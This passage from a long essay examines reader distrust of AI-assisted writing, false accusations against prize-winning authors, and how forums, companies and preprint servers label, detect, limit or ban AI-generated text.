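The finding might also suggest that the distrust would fade if everyone used AI, but readers would then no longer learn anything about the hosts from how they write.

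### What happens when readers find out

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested whether the penalty depends on the kind of text and the amount of AI in it. They had 261 people in Japan read four texts each and rate the supposed author. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, highlighted the sentences in question, and asked them to rate the author again. GPT-4o had in fact written all the texts, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random.

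The 18 texts covered six purposes: persuading, keeping in touch, reflecting on one's life, describing facts, exploring a question and telling a story. The more AI participants thought the author had used, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable the author seemed. Perceived warmth fell most for letters to friends. Compared with factual texts such as an encyclopedia entry, ratings for these letters fell about three points more for caring and two points more for trustworthiness, on scales from −18 to 18.

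The pattern was reversed for competence, which fell almost two points less for letters than for factual texts. The researchers call this a boost to competence, but their figures appear to show only a smaller fall. Readers probably judge a letter to a friend in hospital by whether the author cares, and an encyclopedia entry by what the author knows, which they doubt when AI is involved.

Participants also explained why their ratings had changed. In 103 of the 929 usable explanations, they mentioned a lack of effort or personal involvement, and three quarters of those explanations came from people who thought that AI had written at least half of the text. One participant questioned the sincerity of an apology letter because AI had supposedly written only 10% of it. In another 183 explanations, participants described the AI as suitable help or said that it made no difference, usually when its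 share was under half.

In another 132 explanations, participants complained that the writing was mechanical or unnatural. They had already rated the author after reading the same words, so the disclosure probably changed how the words sounded to them. Disclosure could also help the author. Some people who heard that the text contained no AI praised the author's intelligence and sincerity, although the author did not exist.

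Participants rated the same author twice, and only the news about AI had changed between the ratings, so they may have guessed that the researchers expected a different answer. Zhu and Molnar avoided this problem by comparing separate groups.

Schilke and Reimann reported a similar loss of trust in 2025, from thirteen experiments on people in various jobs, including professors and analysts. Participants had less trust in people who admitted using AI than in those who did not mention it, and trust fell further when someone else exposed the use. According to Nakano and colleagues, the loss was smaller among participants who liked AI.

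This gives writers a reason to hide their AI use. Suppose admitting it lowers readers' trust by 2 points and getting caught hiding it lowers trust by 3. Hiding it then loses less trust on average unless the chance of getting caught is above two thirds. If readers are as unsuspecting as the people who read Alex's emails, that chance will usually be far lower.

The penalty for creative writing is consistent but smaller. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. In one, everyone read a poem by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some readers that ChatGPT had written it and others that a poet had. Across all the experiments, believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. A poem that would have scored 5 out of 7 would get about 4.7. Raj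 told PsyPost that the experiments didn't measure how good AI writing is, because they varied only the stated author.

The figures for the poems and the emails are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Still, it makes sense that people react more strongly when they are judging a person. Readers can still find a poem good after learning that no one struggled to write it, but learning that a friend had a chatbot write a thank-you letter may change how they see the friend.

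### Effort, legitimacy or dislike of AI

At least three reasons could explain the penalty. Readers may think the writer was lazy. They may think using AI breaks the rules of the situation, which is roughly what Schilke and Reimann mean when they attribute the loss of trust to lower legitimacy. Or they may simply dislike AI. Most experiments only tell participants that AI wrote the text, which could trigger all three reactions at once.

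A better test would keep the words of an apology the same and vary how Alex produced it:

| How Alex produced the apology | Rating if effort matters | Rating if legitimacy matters | Rating if people dislike AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed it in two minutes | Low | High | High |
| Had a chatbot write it in two minutes | Low | Low | Low |
| Spent two hours revising it with a chatbot | High | Low | Low |
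| Had a friend write it in two minutes | Low | Low | High |

Each explanation predicts a different set of ratings. Researchers could also change the rules, for example by telling participants that Alex's employer requires staff to use a chatbot. That should raise Alex's ratings if participants care about legitimacy, but not if they care about effort or dislike AI.

Asking participants afterwards whether Alex seemed lazy or insincere is less informative, because people who are annoyed with somebody tend to rate them lower on everything. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, ratings of the ten qualities were so closely correlated that they amounted to almost a single measurement. Raj and colleagues found that a loss of perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the penalty in creative writing, but readers who dislike AI may call a poem inauthentic because of that dislike.

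The existing results count against any explanation based on one cause. If the only cause were a dislike of AI, people should also have distrusted Airbnb hosts when they thought that AI had written all the profiles. A lack of effort could explain the complaints about texts written mostly by AI, but it cannot easily explain why somebody would object to an apology that was 90% the author's own work.

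Zhu and Molnar summarise an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI to write an apology. The effect was weaker if the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. This fits explanations based on both effort and legitimacy, since a person who only needs a translation has still had to decide what to say.

Legitimacy probably explains the most about readers' reactions, because it can explain why people accept AI in a manual but resent it in a letter to a sick friend. When AI did nearly all the work, the writer also seems lazy, which makes the reaction worse.

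### What 668 blog readers say they do

In June 2026, Cynthia Dunlop published a survey on Write That Blog about how people react when they think that AI wrote or helped to write a technical blog post. Dunlop had shared it on X, Bluesky and LinkedIn and received 668 responses. People could choose more than one reaction:

| Reaction or opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stop reading immediately | 78% |
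| Avoid the author in future | 71% |
| Downvote the post if possible | 57% |
| Try to finish, but lose interest | 17% |
| Continue only if the ideas seem authentic | about 15% |
| Would react differently if a non-native speaker had used AI for language help | 23% |
| Prefer the author's own wording, even if awkward, to an AI-polished version | 98% |

One respondent goes further by removing offending sites from their search results with a browser extension, and another warns acquaintances about the author. A third recognised AI in a new post by a blogger they liked but said nothing because it seemed "kind of a mean thing to say", so that blogger may never learn why readers are leaving.

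The survey shows that many people feel strongly about AI blog posts, but it doesn't measure what share of readers do. Respondents chose to answer a survey on a subject that makes people angry, and 96% rated their concern at 4 or 5 out of 5. Suppose 10,000 people see the invitation and 2,000 of them hate AI blog posts. If 30% of those 2,000 respond but only 1% of the others do, 600 of the 680 responses (88%) will come from people who hate AI blog posts, though they are only 20% of the audience.

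The 98% also depends on how the question described the choice, because few people will say they prefer an AI-polished version to an author's authentic words. A fairer test would show them both versions of a post without labels. In the short-story experiments described earlier, readers who could not tell which stories were by ChatGPT liked ChatGPT's better on average.

People may also not act on their stated preference for human writing. The economist Martin Abel and a colleague gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, telling some that a person had written it and others that AI had. ChatGPT had written it in the style of the novelist Jason Brown (Stuff, 2025). Participants rated the story lower if they thought it was by AI, but they spent just as long reading it and would give up as much money or do as much extra work to reach the end. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued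 human writing more.

Dunlop's respondents might still do what they say. Participants in the paid experiment had already committed some time to the story and had no author to punish, whereas a blog reader can leave with one click. Technical readers also have a practical reason to leave, which several mentioned in their comments. An author who let a chatbot write the post may not know enough to notice its mistakes.

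### Who pays when readers are wrong

Respondents described what they do when they think AI was involved, but most people cannot reliably tell whether it was. Some of the writers they avoid will therefore have written every word themselves.

People writing in a second language have an especially difficult choice. A Polish engineer who publishes a post in imperfect English has the stated support of 98% of respondents, though some of them may still give up on a confusing paragraph. If the engineer has a chatbot correct the English, only 23% would make any allowance. One non-native speaker said they would still rather read a bad translation in the author's voice, because AI exaggerates the tone. Others distinguished between a chatbot translating an engineer's thoughts and generating new ones, but readers can't always tell which it did.

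Detection software used to be a serious danger to non-native English writers, but it has improved. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that most studies of the detector Pangram have found no false positives for non-native English writing. Other readers may now be the greater risk, since they can downvote a careful, formal post without checking whether AI wrote it.

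The same could happen to some autistic writers. In the study of research abstracts described earlier, people took distant or "soulless" wording as a sign of AI. Readers who do this may misjudge an autistic person who writes very formally or literally, or who leaves out the friendly phrases that others expect. Asking such a person to sound more human is insulting, and they may already work hard to sound the way other people want.

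### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

On 12 May 2026, the magazine Granta published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad. The judges admired its "voice of restraint and quiet authority" (The Week, *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*). Six days later, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, posted that the story looked like a "100% AI generated story" (Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026).

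Other readers pointed out phrases they considered typical of AI, and some suggested that Nazir did not exist, though Gizmodo's *The Scandal Over a Supposedly AI-Written Award-Winning Short Story* noted that he does. Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) reports that somebody then ran all the winning stories since 2012 through Pangram without the writers' express permission. Pangram flagged Nazir's story and two others as containing at least some AI writing.

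Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* mentions evidence from outside the story. Nazir had posted enthusiastically about AI on LinkedIn, his Facebook page contained poems that people thought were AI-generated, and his photograph for the prize was apparently made with AI. This makes it somewhat more likely that he would use AI for a story, but many people who like AI don't use it for everything.

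The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had not used detectors. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, its director-general, Farook (2026), explained that giving the unpublished stories to a detector would raise problems of consent and ownership. All the shortlisted writers had said they had not used AI. Until a better method existed, the prize would have to operate on "the principle of trust".

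The Foundation then spent a month discussing the creative process with every regional winner and examining working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On 22 June, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) announced that the Foundation was satisfied AI had not written the winning stories. On 30 June, Nazir won the overall prize (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026), which had drawn 7,806 entries.

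The Foundation had an interest in clearing its own winners, and outsiders have to take its word for what the drafts contained. But it had better evidence than the accusers, because it could see how the story had developed and ask Nazir about it. The accusers had only the finished story, a detector's result and some posts about other things.

The damage remained after the writers were cleared. Granta stopped publishing the prize's winners, ending an arrangement that had lasted since 2012. Aruparayil, another regional winner, had also given the Foundation evidence of how she wrote her story, which Pangram had flagged as partly AI-generated. She wondered how she could trust readers who did not trust their own judgement, according to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*.

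### Two more prizes

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", about a father who ruins his family by buying exotic fish. Within days, The Atlantic reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged nearly the whole story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI and said parts of the story came from his own life.

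Some people pointed out that the story was unlike Kundizeza's earlier work. He replied that writers do not work from "a single fixed template" and can improve a great deal in five years (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*).

The Caine Prize's investigators interviewed the people involved and examined drafts and timestamps. They concluded that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours and let him keep the award. The Atlantic defended its article to NPR by saying that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winners as human. But even a detector that wrongly flagged one in ten stories like these would have about a 7% chance of classifying all 25 as human.

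Much larger tests have found that Pangram hardly ever flags human writing, so its result was a good reason to investigate. But those tests used mostly other kinds of text, and the investigators also had 27 hours of recorded work to weigh against the result. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe Pangram's result.

In September, an anonymous account on X claimed that AI had written almost all of a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien, which had sold about 35,000 copies. Orélien denied it, but the Goncourt Academy removed the book from contention for France's most prestigious literary prize (Cordingley, 2026, *Ghostwriting or Genius?*).

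All the authors accused in these prize scandals were nonwhite, and the chair of the Caine Prize, Ellah Wakatama, called the accusations racist. More accurate detection software would only partly address that charge, because people choose which texts to check. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one story in 100, regardless of who wrote it. If suspicious readers check 500 stories by African writers and 50 by British writers, they will falsely accuse about five African writers and probably no more than one British writer.

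### What writers do about it

Writers who worry about being accused of using AI can remove anything readers associate with it, such as em dashes, lists of three and the word "crucial", even if they have written that way for decades. This may prevent a few accusations, but the tells keep changing, and the writers give up part of their own voice to avoid sounding like a program trained on similar writing. Newer versions of ChatGPT use fewer em dashes than professional writers do, so removing them could even make a person's prose more like a chatbot's.

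In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested how a warning about AI detection affects people who can use a chatbot while writing. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot beside the page. Twelve saw a notice saying that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and nine did not. The notice didn't threaten any punishment or explain how to avoid detection.

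All but a few of the warned writers still used the chatbot. Most writers in both groups submitted text that closely matched one of its answers. The warned writers exchanged slightly more messages with it, an average of three per piece compared with 2.4, and spent about two minutes longer on each piece.

Tabach then showed 251 other people pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and asked which was by a human. They chose the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach calculates that this would hardly ever happen by chance, but the calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same 41 texts by 21 people. One unusual writer can therefore change the result a lot. A warned participant who never messaged the chatbot wrote two texts that the judges chose 72% and 76% of the time, and without that person the overall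 figure falls to about 52%.

Tabach also measured features such as sentence length, contractions and the use of "I", and found no clear difference between the groups. He concludes that the judges noticed something these measurements missed. That is possible, but with so few writers, the two groups may have differed from the start. Tabach assigned people to the groups alternately as they arrived, and some dropped out. The judges did seem to notice the one writer who had worked alone.

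Keeping drafts harms a writer's prose less than removing tells does. A novelist can save a dated copy every evening or write in a program that records every change. But even honest writers may not have such a record. Nazir said he used speech-to-text software, according to Slashdot's *Short Story Accused of Being AI-written Goes on to Win*, and a dictated paragraph can appear in a document all at once, much like a pasted one. Someone who types a two-line comment straight into a forum has no drafts to show.

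## Labels, bans and proof of the writing process

Prize investigators can interview an author and read through old drafts. Forum moderators may have dozens of posts to deal with in a day, often by people they know nothing about, so they need something quicker. The measures that communities now use differ in how much trouble they cause for honest writers and for cheats:

| Measure | What it shows | Trouble for an honest writer | Trouble for a cheat | How it tends to fail |
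|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by the author | What the author will admit | A sentence, and the loss of some readers | None | Authors exaggerate how much they edited |
| Label or ban based on a detector | Whether the wording resembles a model's | Usually none, occasionally an appeal | Rewording, or training a model on one person's style | Disguised text gets through |
| Version history | How a text grew | Keeping all the drafts in one program | Adding generated text in stages | Dictated and very short texts have little history |
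| Keystroke record | Which keys somebody pressed, and when | Letting others see every deleted word | Retyping the text, or running a script that types | Nobody can tell where the words came from |
| Signed certificate | That the author made a promise | A form, and perhaps a fee | A lie, with some risk | Few people check |
| Track record | How the writer's earlier posts turned out | Months or years of posting | Building up or buying an account | New members have none |
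| Answers to questions | Whether the writer understands the text | Time | Little in writing, more in conversation | A chatbot writes the answers |
| Vouching | That a member trusts the writer | Getting to know somebody | Finding one careless member | Members vouch only for people they know |
| Limit on volume | Nothing about any single text | A wait, if the writer is prolific | Opening more accounts | Many people each post a little |

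### LessWrong's one minute per 50 words

In March 2025, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed established members to use AI in their writing if they added significant value to the AI's text and vouched for everything in the result. They also had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they should spend at least one minute on every 50 words. First-time posters could not use AI text at all.

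By that standard, a 1,000-word post needs at least 20 minutes of its author's time, while each reader needs about four minutes to read it. The essayist Gwern had similarly suggested in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. But moderators had no way to check that a member had spent the 20 minutes writing, since the member could leave the draft open, do something else and then press the button.

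Moderators could judge the style, so that condition became the rule in practice. They later admitted that it had amounted to a ban on LLM writing, which they enforced mostly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced the guideline in March 2026. Text that a model wrote now counts as LLM output even if a person edited it afterwards, and so does text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. A footnote on "substantially" reads, "We'll know it when we see it." Authors must put LLM output in a marked block that names the model, or in a collapsible section. Light editing by a model doesn't make text LLM output, and neither does a model's help with finding facts and arguments, as long as a person writes the sentences.

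A detector screens the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. Established members used to escape most of this screening but now get much the same treatment as newcomers, and the moderators have said they are lowering the threshold. In 2025 one moderator expected detection to stop working within months, but the software has improved a great deal since then. The site lists rejected posts in a public log, usually with a reason, so anyone can look for mistakes (*[New] Rejected Content Section* describes how the log works).

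The new rule draws on TsviBT's argument about testimony, but it doesn't depend on the claim that models have no minds. It is enough for the moderators that somebody other than the author produced the text. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a sentence, the author may reread it and find that they aren't confident about it.

### Authors who edit heavily with AI

The AI researcher Neel Nanda objected to the new rule. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording and samples of earlier writing, and edits the result. The rule as written would apparently have required a label on several of Nanda's most popular posts, and Nanda expected readers to take the label as a sign of slop. Nanda would have broken the rule or published the posts elsewhere.

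Nanda proposed a tag with a scale showing how much AI had contributed to a post. A moderator replied that this would hardly help. Posts on LessWrong often report experiences, such as being surprised by a result, and a reader who learns that AI wrote half of a post still doesn't know whether the surprise was real. Nanda then suggested that authors declare that they endorse the whole post as fully as if they had written it without AI. The moderator didn't trust authors to judge this, because even respected members had been getting it wrong, though less often than new ones.

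The moderators decided that Nanda's posts were acceptable. They had not been thinking of dictation when they wrote the rule, and they thought lightly tidying a transcript was fine. The detector had also given the posts a score of zero. The decision was sensible, but it means the rule is looser in practice than as written. A less prominent author with the same routine might think the rule forbids it and give up, or might fail the screening because their model changed more of the wording. Authors can ask a moderator to check a post before they publish, which takes time on both sides.

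The moderators also disagreed about how noticeable the blocks should be. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, had tried to make them unobtrusive, using a different typeface with small marks at the beginning and end. Habryka wanted authors to feel free to use AI and to label it. Another moderator, who worried more about the effect of LLM text on the site's culture, wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that people skimming a post would not mistake them for the author's own words.

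Many readers could hardly see the blocks. One was about to complain that the announcement broke its own rule, then noticed that its AI passage was in a block. The people who ran Gwern's website had tried a similar change of typeface to mark editors' insertions, but abandoned it because even they often overlooked it.

More conspicuous blocks would solve that problem but would also give authors more reason to avoid using them. One reader was content with subtle blocks that authors would use without hesitation, "because then I'll know who to ignore".

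### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum began by requiring authors, from May 2026, to say at the top of a post if they had used an LLM to write a substantial part of it. One member argued that the first line of an essay should interest the reader and that the disclosure could go further down. Toby Tremlett, who wrote the policy with a colleague, replied that people might then read half a post before learning that AI had written it. He also admitted that he wanted to make drafting with AI slightly less attractive.

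Within two months, Tremlett and Francis had seen the rule fail in two ways. Some people added statements that nobody required, though they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others posted generated text and claimed to have edited it substantially. The statements were therefore a better guide to an author's caution than to how much of the post came from a model.

On 3 July the forum dropped the requirement and began to scan new posts with Pangram, though not comments or short, informal posts. A scanned post now gets either no label or one that describes it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators chose broad categories to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. An author who disagrees with a label can write to the moderators.

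Authors can save a draft, wait a few seconds and see which label it would get. This spares honest authors an unpleasant surprise, but someone with a generated post can also keep rewording it until the label disappears. Rewording takes some work, and the effort will probably stop careless people more often than determined ones.

In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed*, a daily reader wanted the forum to delete fully AI-generated posts instead of only labelling them, or at least to show the labels in the list of all posts. The reader complained that many of the 15 to 20 posts that appeared each day were long, vaguely titled and by new users, and that most of these turned out to be fully AI-generated. Because the list didn't show the labels, the reader had to open a post to find out.

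Another member, who works more than 60 hours a week and writes slowly, often has to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it. The member felt increasingly alienated from a community they had belonged to for about six years. The head of the team that runs the forum also hesitated to ban AI-written posts, and cited a good post that two people produced by speaking their detailed thoughts into an LLM. The team moves some poor posts off the front page but decides case by case.

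The thread contains no counts from before and after July, so it can't show whether the labels discouraged anyone from posting generated text. The labels can save readers time only if they see them before opening a post.

### Hacker News and grammar checkers

In February 2026, Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* compared comments by new accounts on Hacker News with recent comments in general, and found that the new accounts were ten times more likely to use em dashes. Its author had also noticed new accounts that posted only digits or random letters, apparently because a bot had malfunctioned. The tenfold difference suggests that something unusual was happening among the new accounts, although em dashes are a poor way to identify a particular bot.

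The following month, Hacker News adopted a rule: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." Some users objected to the words "AI-edited". One asked whether it would count as editing to ask an AI for synonyms.

The site's moderator, who posts as dang, explained that those words were there to protect users who worried about their English. They would run a comment through ChatGPT to correct the grammar, and other users would then attack them for posting AI text. The rule was meant to warn them before that happened. It has many grey areas, and dang said moderators had to apply it with caution.

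A user who fixes typos with an LLM pointed out that moderators notice only the comments that AI has visibly changed. If 95 people remove a typo and five let the model rewrite everything, the moderators will notice the five, so they can't tell from experience how often AI editing does harm.

By mid-2026, dang was saying that nobody could know for sure which comments were generated, but that the site was "getting inundated" and had to use imperfect measures. When dang looked into individual cases, most of the users had used a tool such as a grammar checker, which they did not think of as AI editing. Users who argue with a moderator are probably more honest than those who quietly open another account, so these cases don't show that most of the banned comments were innocent. But some of the people dang wanted to protect are getting caught.

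A non-native speaker raised the same problem in the LessWrong post *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?* The writer comes up with the ideas, drafts the text and then has an LLM correct the grammar and phrasing. The writer argued that removing such a post because it sounds like an LLM defeats the purpose of the rule. On Hacker News, dang had said in 2025 that the site would be better off with what such people originally wrote, but that a nervous newcomer could not know this. Explaining the rule to newcomers is therefore fairer than banning them for a first offence.

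The ban covers only text that people post on the site. Around July 2026, dang confirmed that the site still had no similar rule for linked articles, although many users flag generated articles or ask to see the prompt instead.

A ban also needs a procedure for deciding who has broken it. In *IFComp 2026 Rule Update*, an organiser of an interactive fiction competition said the team had struggled to enforce an AI ban over several years. The organiser expected critics to end up with no procedure and a rule that people enforced "by vibes".

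### A company that checks its own writing

Oxide has a stricter rule for its public writing. Employees must write blog posts, press releases and social media posts themselves, and Pangram should report the text as entirely human-written before publication. Oxide accepts that employees may occasionally have to reword their own writing to pass. In its experience, though, a flagged passage is much more likely to have come from an LLM, perhaps because the writer accepted a suggestion while editing.

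Oxide also forbids employees to use LLMs to write their emails and chat messages. It allows generated text in operational documents, such as a description of how a system works, but someone must check those documents and take responsibility for them. The distinction makes sense because readers of these documents want them to be correct and seldom care who wrote them, whereas a colleague who gets an email expects to hear from the sender.

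Bryan Cantrill, one of Oxide's founders, added the Pangram requirement shortly after a new version of the detector came out in the summer. He compares AI text to email spam in *The revolt of the reader* (The Observation Deck, 2026). In the early 2000s many people feared that spam would ruin email, but filters became so good that sending it was hardly profitable any more. Detectors might do the same to AI text produced in bulk, since a filter that stops 99% of messages can ruin a spammer who needs a million deliveries to make money. But someone who wants a single essay to pass can test it on the same detector first, and a model trained on one author's books can produce passages that a detector hardly ever flags.

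The requirement was still in force in late November 2026. It suits Oxide because the company hires people partly for their writing. A public forum that copied it would exclude people who have something useful to report but need help writing it up.

### Revision histories

A writer can also show how a text was written. Google Docs and similar programs keep earlier versions of a document, and LessWrong's new editor saves revisions as the author works. A reader might learn from these that a post took three evenings, that the second section originally came first, and that the author changed "proves" to "suggests" on the last day.

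Writers who already use such a program get this record without extra work. But a long series of small changes doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, because a cheat can add generated text a paragraph at a time or have an AI agent do it. LessWrong's editor, for example, lets an agent with a link to the draft insert and revise text while the author watches.

Craig Green, an EA Forum member, suggested that authors could publish their chatbot conversations. This might help non-native speakers in particular, because readers could compare their original thoughts with the polished version, though authors would still choose which conversations to show. LessWrong's moderators are considering a similar feature that would show the prompt behind a block of AI-generated text and how much a person changed the output.

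### What a keystroke record shows

A keystroke record contains more detail than a revision history. It shows which keys somebody pressed and when, including the words they deleted.

Suppose three people each submit a 600-word post about repairing a tent. Ana composes hers at the keyboard. Ben has a chatbot write his and retypes it from another window. Cal wrote a draft by hand on the train and copies it out at home. Their records might look like this:

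| | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the keyboard | 65 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Words typed | 1,050 | 615 | 620 |
| Words deleted | 450 | 15 | 20 |
| Order of work | Goes back to the opening twice | Start to finish | Start to finish |

The records show that Ana worked differently from Ben, but not that Ben worked differently from Cal. The software records only keystrokes, not the chatbot in Ben's other window or the notebook on Cal's desk. Accusing everyone who types steadily from start to finish of using a chatbot would be unfair to Cal and to people who plan a whole post in their heads first.

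Ben could also make his record look like Ana's. He could ask the chatbot for a rough version as well as a finished one, type the rough version, and then replace parts of it. That might take him half an hour. A script that types with pauses and corrections would take him no time once he had it.

A messy record is therefore weaker evidence of honest writing when more people fake one. Suppose 60 of every 100 honest writers leave a record like Ana's, compared with 5 of every 100 people who retype generated text. Such a record is then 12 times as common among honest writers. If a forum starts to require these records and 40 of every 100 people who retype generated text learn to fake them, the record is only 1.5 times as common among honest writers.

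Keystroke records could work better against people who post in bulk. Ana has to type her post anyway, so recording it takes her no extra time, but someone submitting 50 generated posts a day would need more than 13 hours to retype them. In terms of Spence's model, the requirement is a far greater burden for the bulk poster than for the honest writer. A typing script would remove this advantage too, unless the forum could recognise it.

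A test that included only people like Ana and Ben would make the software look more accurate than it is. A fair test would also need to include people like Cal, people who dictate, and people who are rewarded for fooling the software.

Records are probably most useful when someone can question the writer about them. Ana could explain why she cut the paragraph about seam tape, but Ben might struggle to explain a change that a chatbot had made for him. The Caine Prize's investigators used both records and the writer's explanations. Most forums couldn't do this for every post, but they could do it for the occasional serious dispute.

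Keeping a full record of the writing process creates considerable privacy risks. The record could include an angry sentence that the writer deleted, or a patient's name that a nurse typed and then removed. People's typing rhythms also differ enough to help identify them, and an unusual rhythm might reveal a disability. Writers could reduce these risks by keeping the record on their own computers and showing it only if accused, but an anonymous whistleblower could hardly do even that without risking being identified.

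### Certificates of human authorship

A certificate usually depends on the writer's word. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has offered a "Human Authored" mark for books since 2025. Authors who use it declare that a person wrote the text, though it allows minor help from AI, such as a spelling check. The writers shortlisted for the Commonwealth Prize made a similar promise.

Readers have some reason to trust a promise like this if the author could lose a lot by breaking it. Suppose an author would gain 10 by lying and lose 200 if exposed. An author who cares only about these amounts will stay honest if the chance of exposure is above 5%. A novelist who hopes to publish again may well be in that position. Somebody who opened an account this morning has almost nothing to lose, so readers would learn very little from a "written by a human" badge on that account's posts.

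### People who can answer for a text

Before Rust adopted its policy in August 2026, the project's reviewers had received dozens of LLM pull requests and had no published rules for them. Nelson recalls contributors who tried to prove they had tested their work by writing "Verification: git diff --check". That command checks for stray spaces and leftover conflict markers, so it shows almost nothing about whether the code works, though it looked like evidence of care to anyone who didn't know what it did.

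Asking contributors about their work is a better test. LLVM is a collection of tools that many programming languages use to turn code into working programs. The proposal *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* would require LLVM contributors to review what they submit and be prepared to answer questions about it. They could use an LLM but should never have to say, "I don't know, an LLM did it". An earlier draft asked contributors to "own" their work, but the requirement to review it and answer questions is more precise and easier to enforce.

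People can paste a reviewer's written question into an LLM, as some of Rust's contributors did. This is harder in a call, but a call also takes up the reviewer's time, and reviewers often have the least to spare.

Some people also want writers to give their real names. Vasco Grilo said on the EA Forum that he cared less about who wrote a text than about whether somebody could be held accountable for it. He wondered whether the forum should ban anonymous users after giving them a chance to identify themselves. Requiring real names would give writers more to lose, but it would also silence some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee with a complaint about their employer.

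With vouching, members take some responsibility for each other. *Vouch* (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026) describes a tool for this that the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026. A project that uses it accepts contributions only from people an existing contributor has vouched for. Contributors can also denounce someone, which blocks that person. Each project decides whom to vouch for and why.

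Vouching works well for a small team whose members know each other. Critics thought it was riskier for projects to rely on each other's lists, because one careless project could let in people whom all the others then trusted. Somebody also still has to judge the person instead of the text, and critics doubted that busy contributors would examine strangers or keep the lists up to date.

### Limits on how much people can post

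Limits on volume save moderators time without requiring anyone to judge who wrote each text. In November 2025, SocArXiv, a site where social scientists share papers before publication, stopped accepting most new papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), said the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, give them time to write a policy and encourage authors to publish such papers elsewhere. SocArXiv still accepted some empirical studies of AI in society, but it must have turned away careful work on other AI topics.

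On 1 October 2026, the much larger preprint server arXiv instead limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the limit a stopgap.

A cap like this does little to reduce the number of submissions if most people submit only one or two papers. Suppose 10,000 people submit one paper each and 100 people submit ten each, for a total of 11,000. A cap of two would stop 800 of them, or about 7%. If 1,000 more people then submitted one paper each, the total would be above 11,000 again. Prolific authors can also ask a colleague to submit for them. The cap mainly prevents a few people from taking a large share of the moderators' time.

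### What happens to newcomers

Most of these substitutes favour people whom a community already knows. When employers could no longer learn much from job proposals, they relied more on work histories, which new workers didn't have. The same can happen on forums. According to Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026), dang was considering limits on Show HN, where people present their own projects, after a request to restrict new accounts became a popular thread. According to a message quoted in *Can anyone point me to a ShowHN first post policy documentation?*, new users should first get to know the community and "become a good contributor", which is discouraging for somebody who has just spent a year on a useful program.

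The usual reply is that newcomers also suffer without restrictions. In the EA Forum thread, a newcomer was grateful for the idea of giving new members a chance, and someone replied that this was why stricter rules were necessary, because AI posts were drowning newcomers out. If new accounts publish 20 posts in a day and 15 are generated, a reader who opens four at random will find one by a person, on average. If the forum removes 14 of the generated posts, a reader who opens four of the remaining six will find more than three by people, on average.

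That is a strong argument for screening, but only for the sake of newcomers whose posts pass. Screening doesn't help a new member who had a chatbot correct their English. LessWrong is also stricter with new users. It is unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly marked LLM text, while an established member may publish such a post and see how readers react.

Volume limits can disadvantage newcomers less than reputation requirements do. arXiv's cap doesn't affect a student with one paper to submit, but it makes a professor who submits five a month wait. Forums could likewise let every new account make one post a week and have a moderator read it, so newcomers could start posting before they had a reputation.

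None of this helps much if a whistleblower has a new account and a single post to make. A journalist can help by privately checking the person's identity and documents and publishing the story under the journalist's own name. Casey Newton was trying to do this with the supposed food delivery whistleblower. A genuine source has to trust only one person with that information, and readers can rely on the journalist's record instead of the source's.
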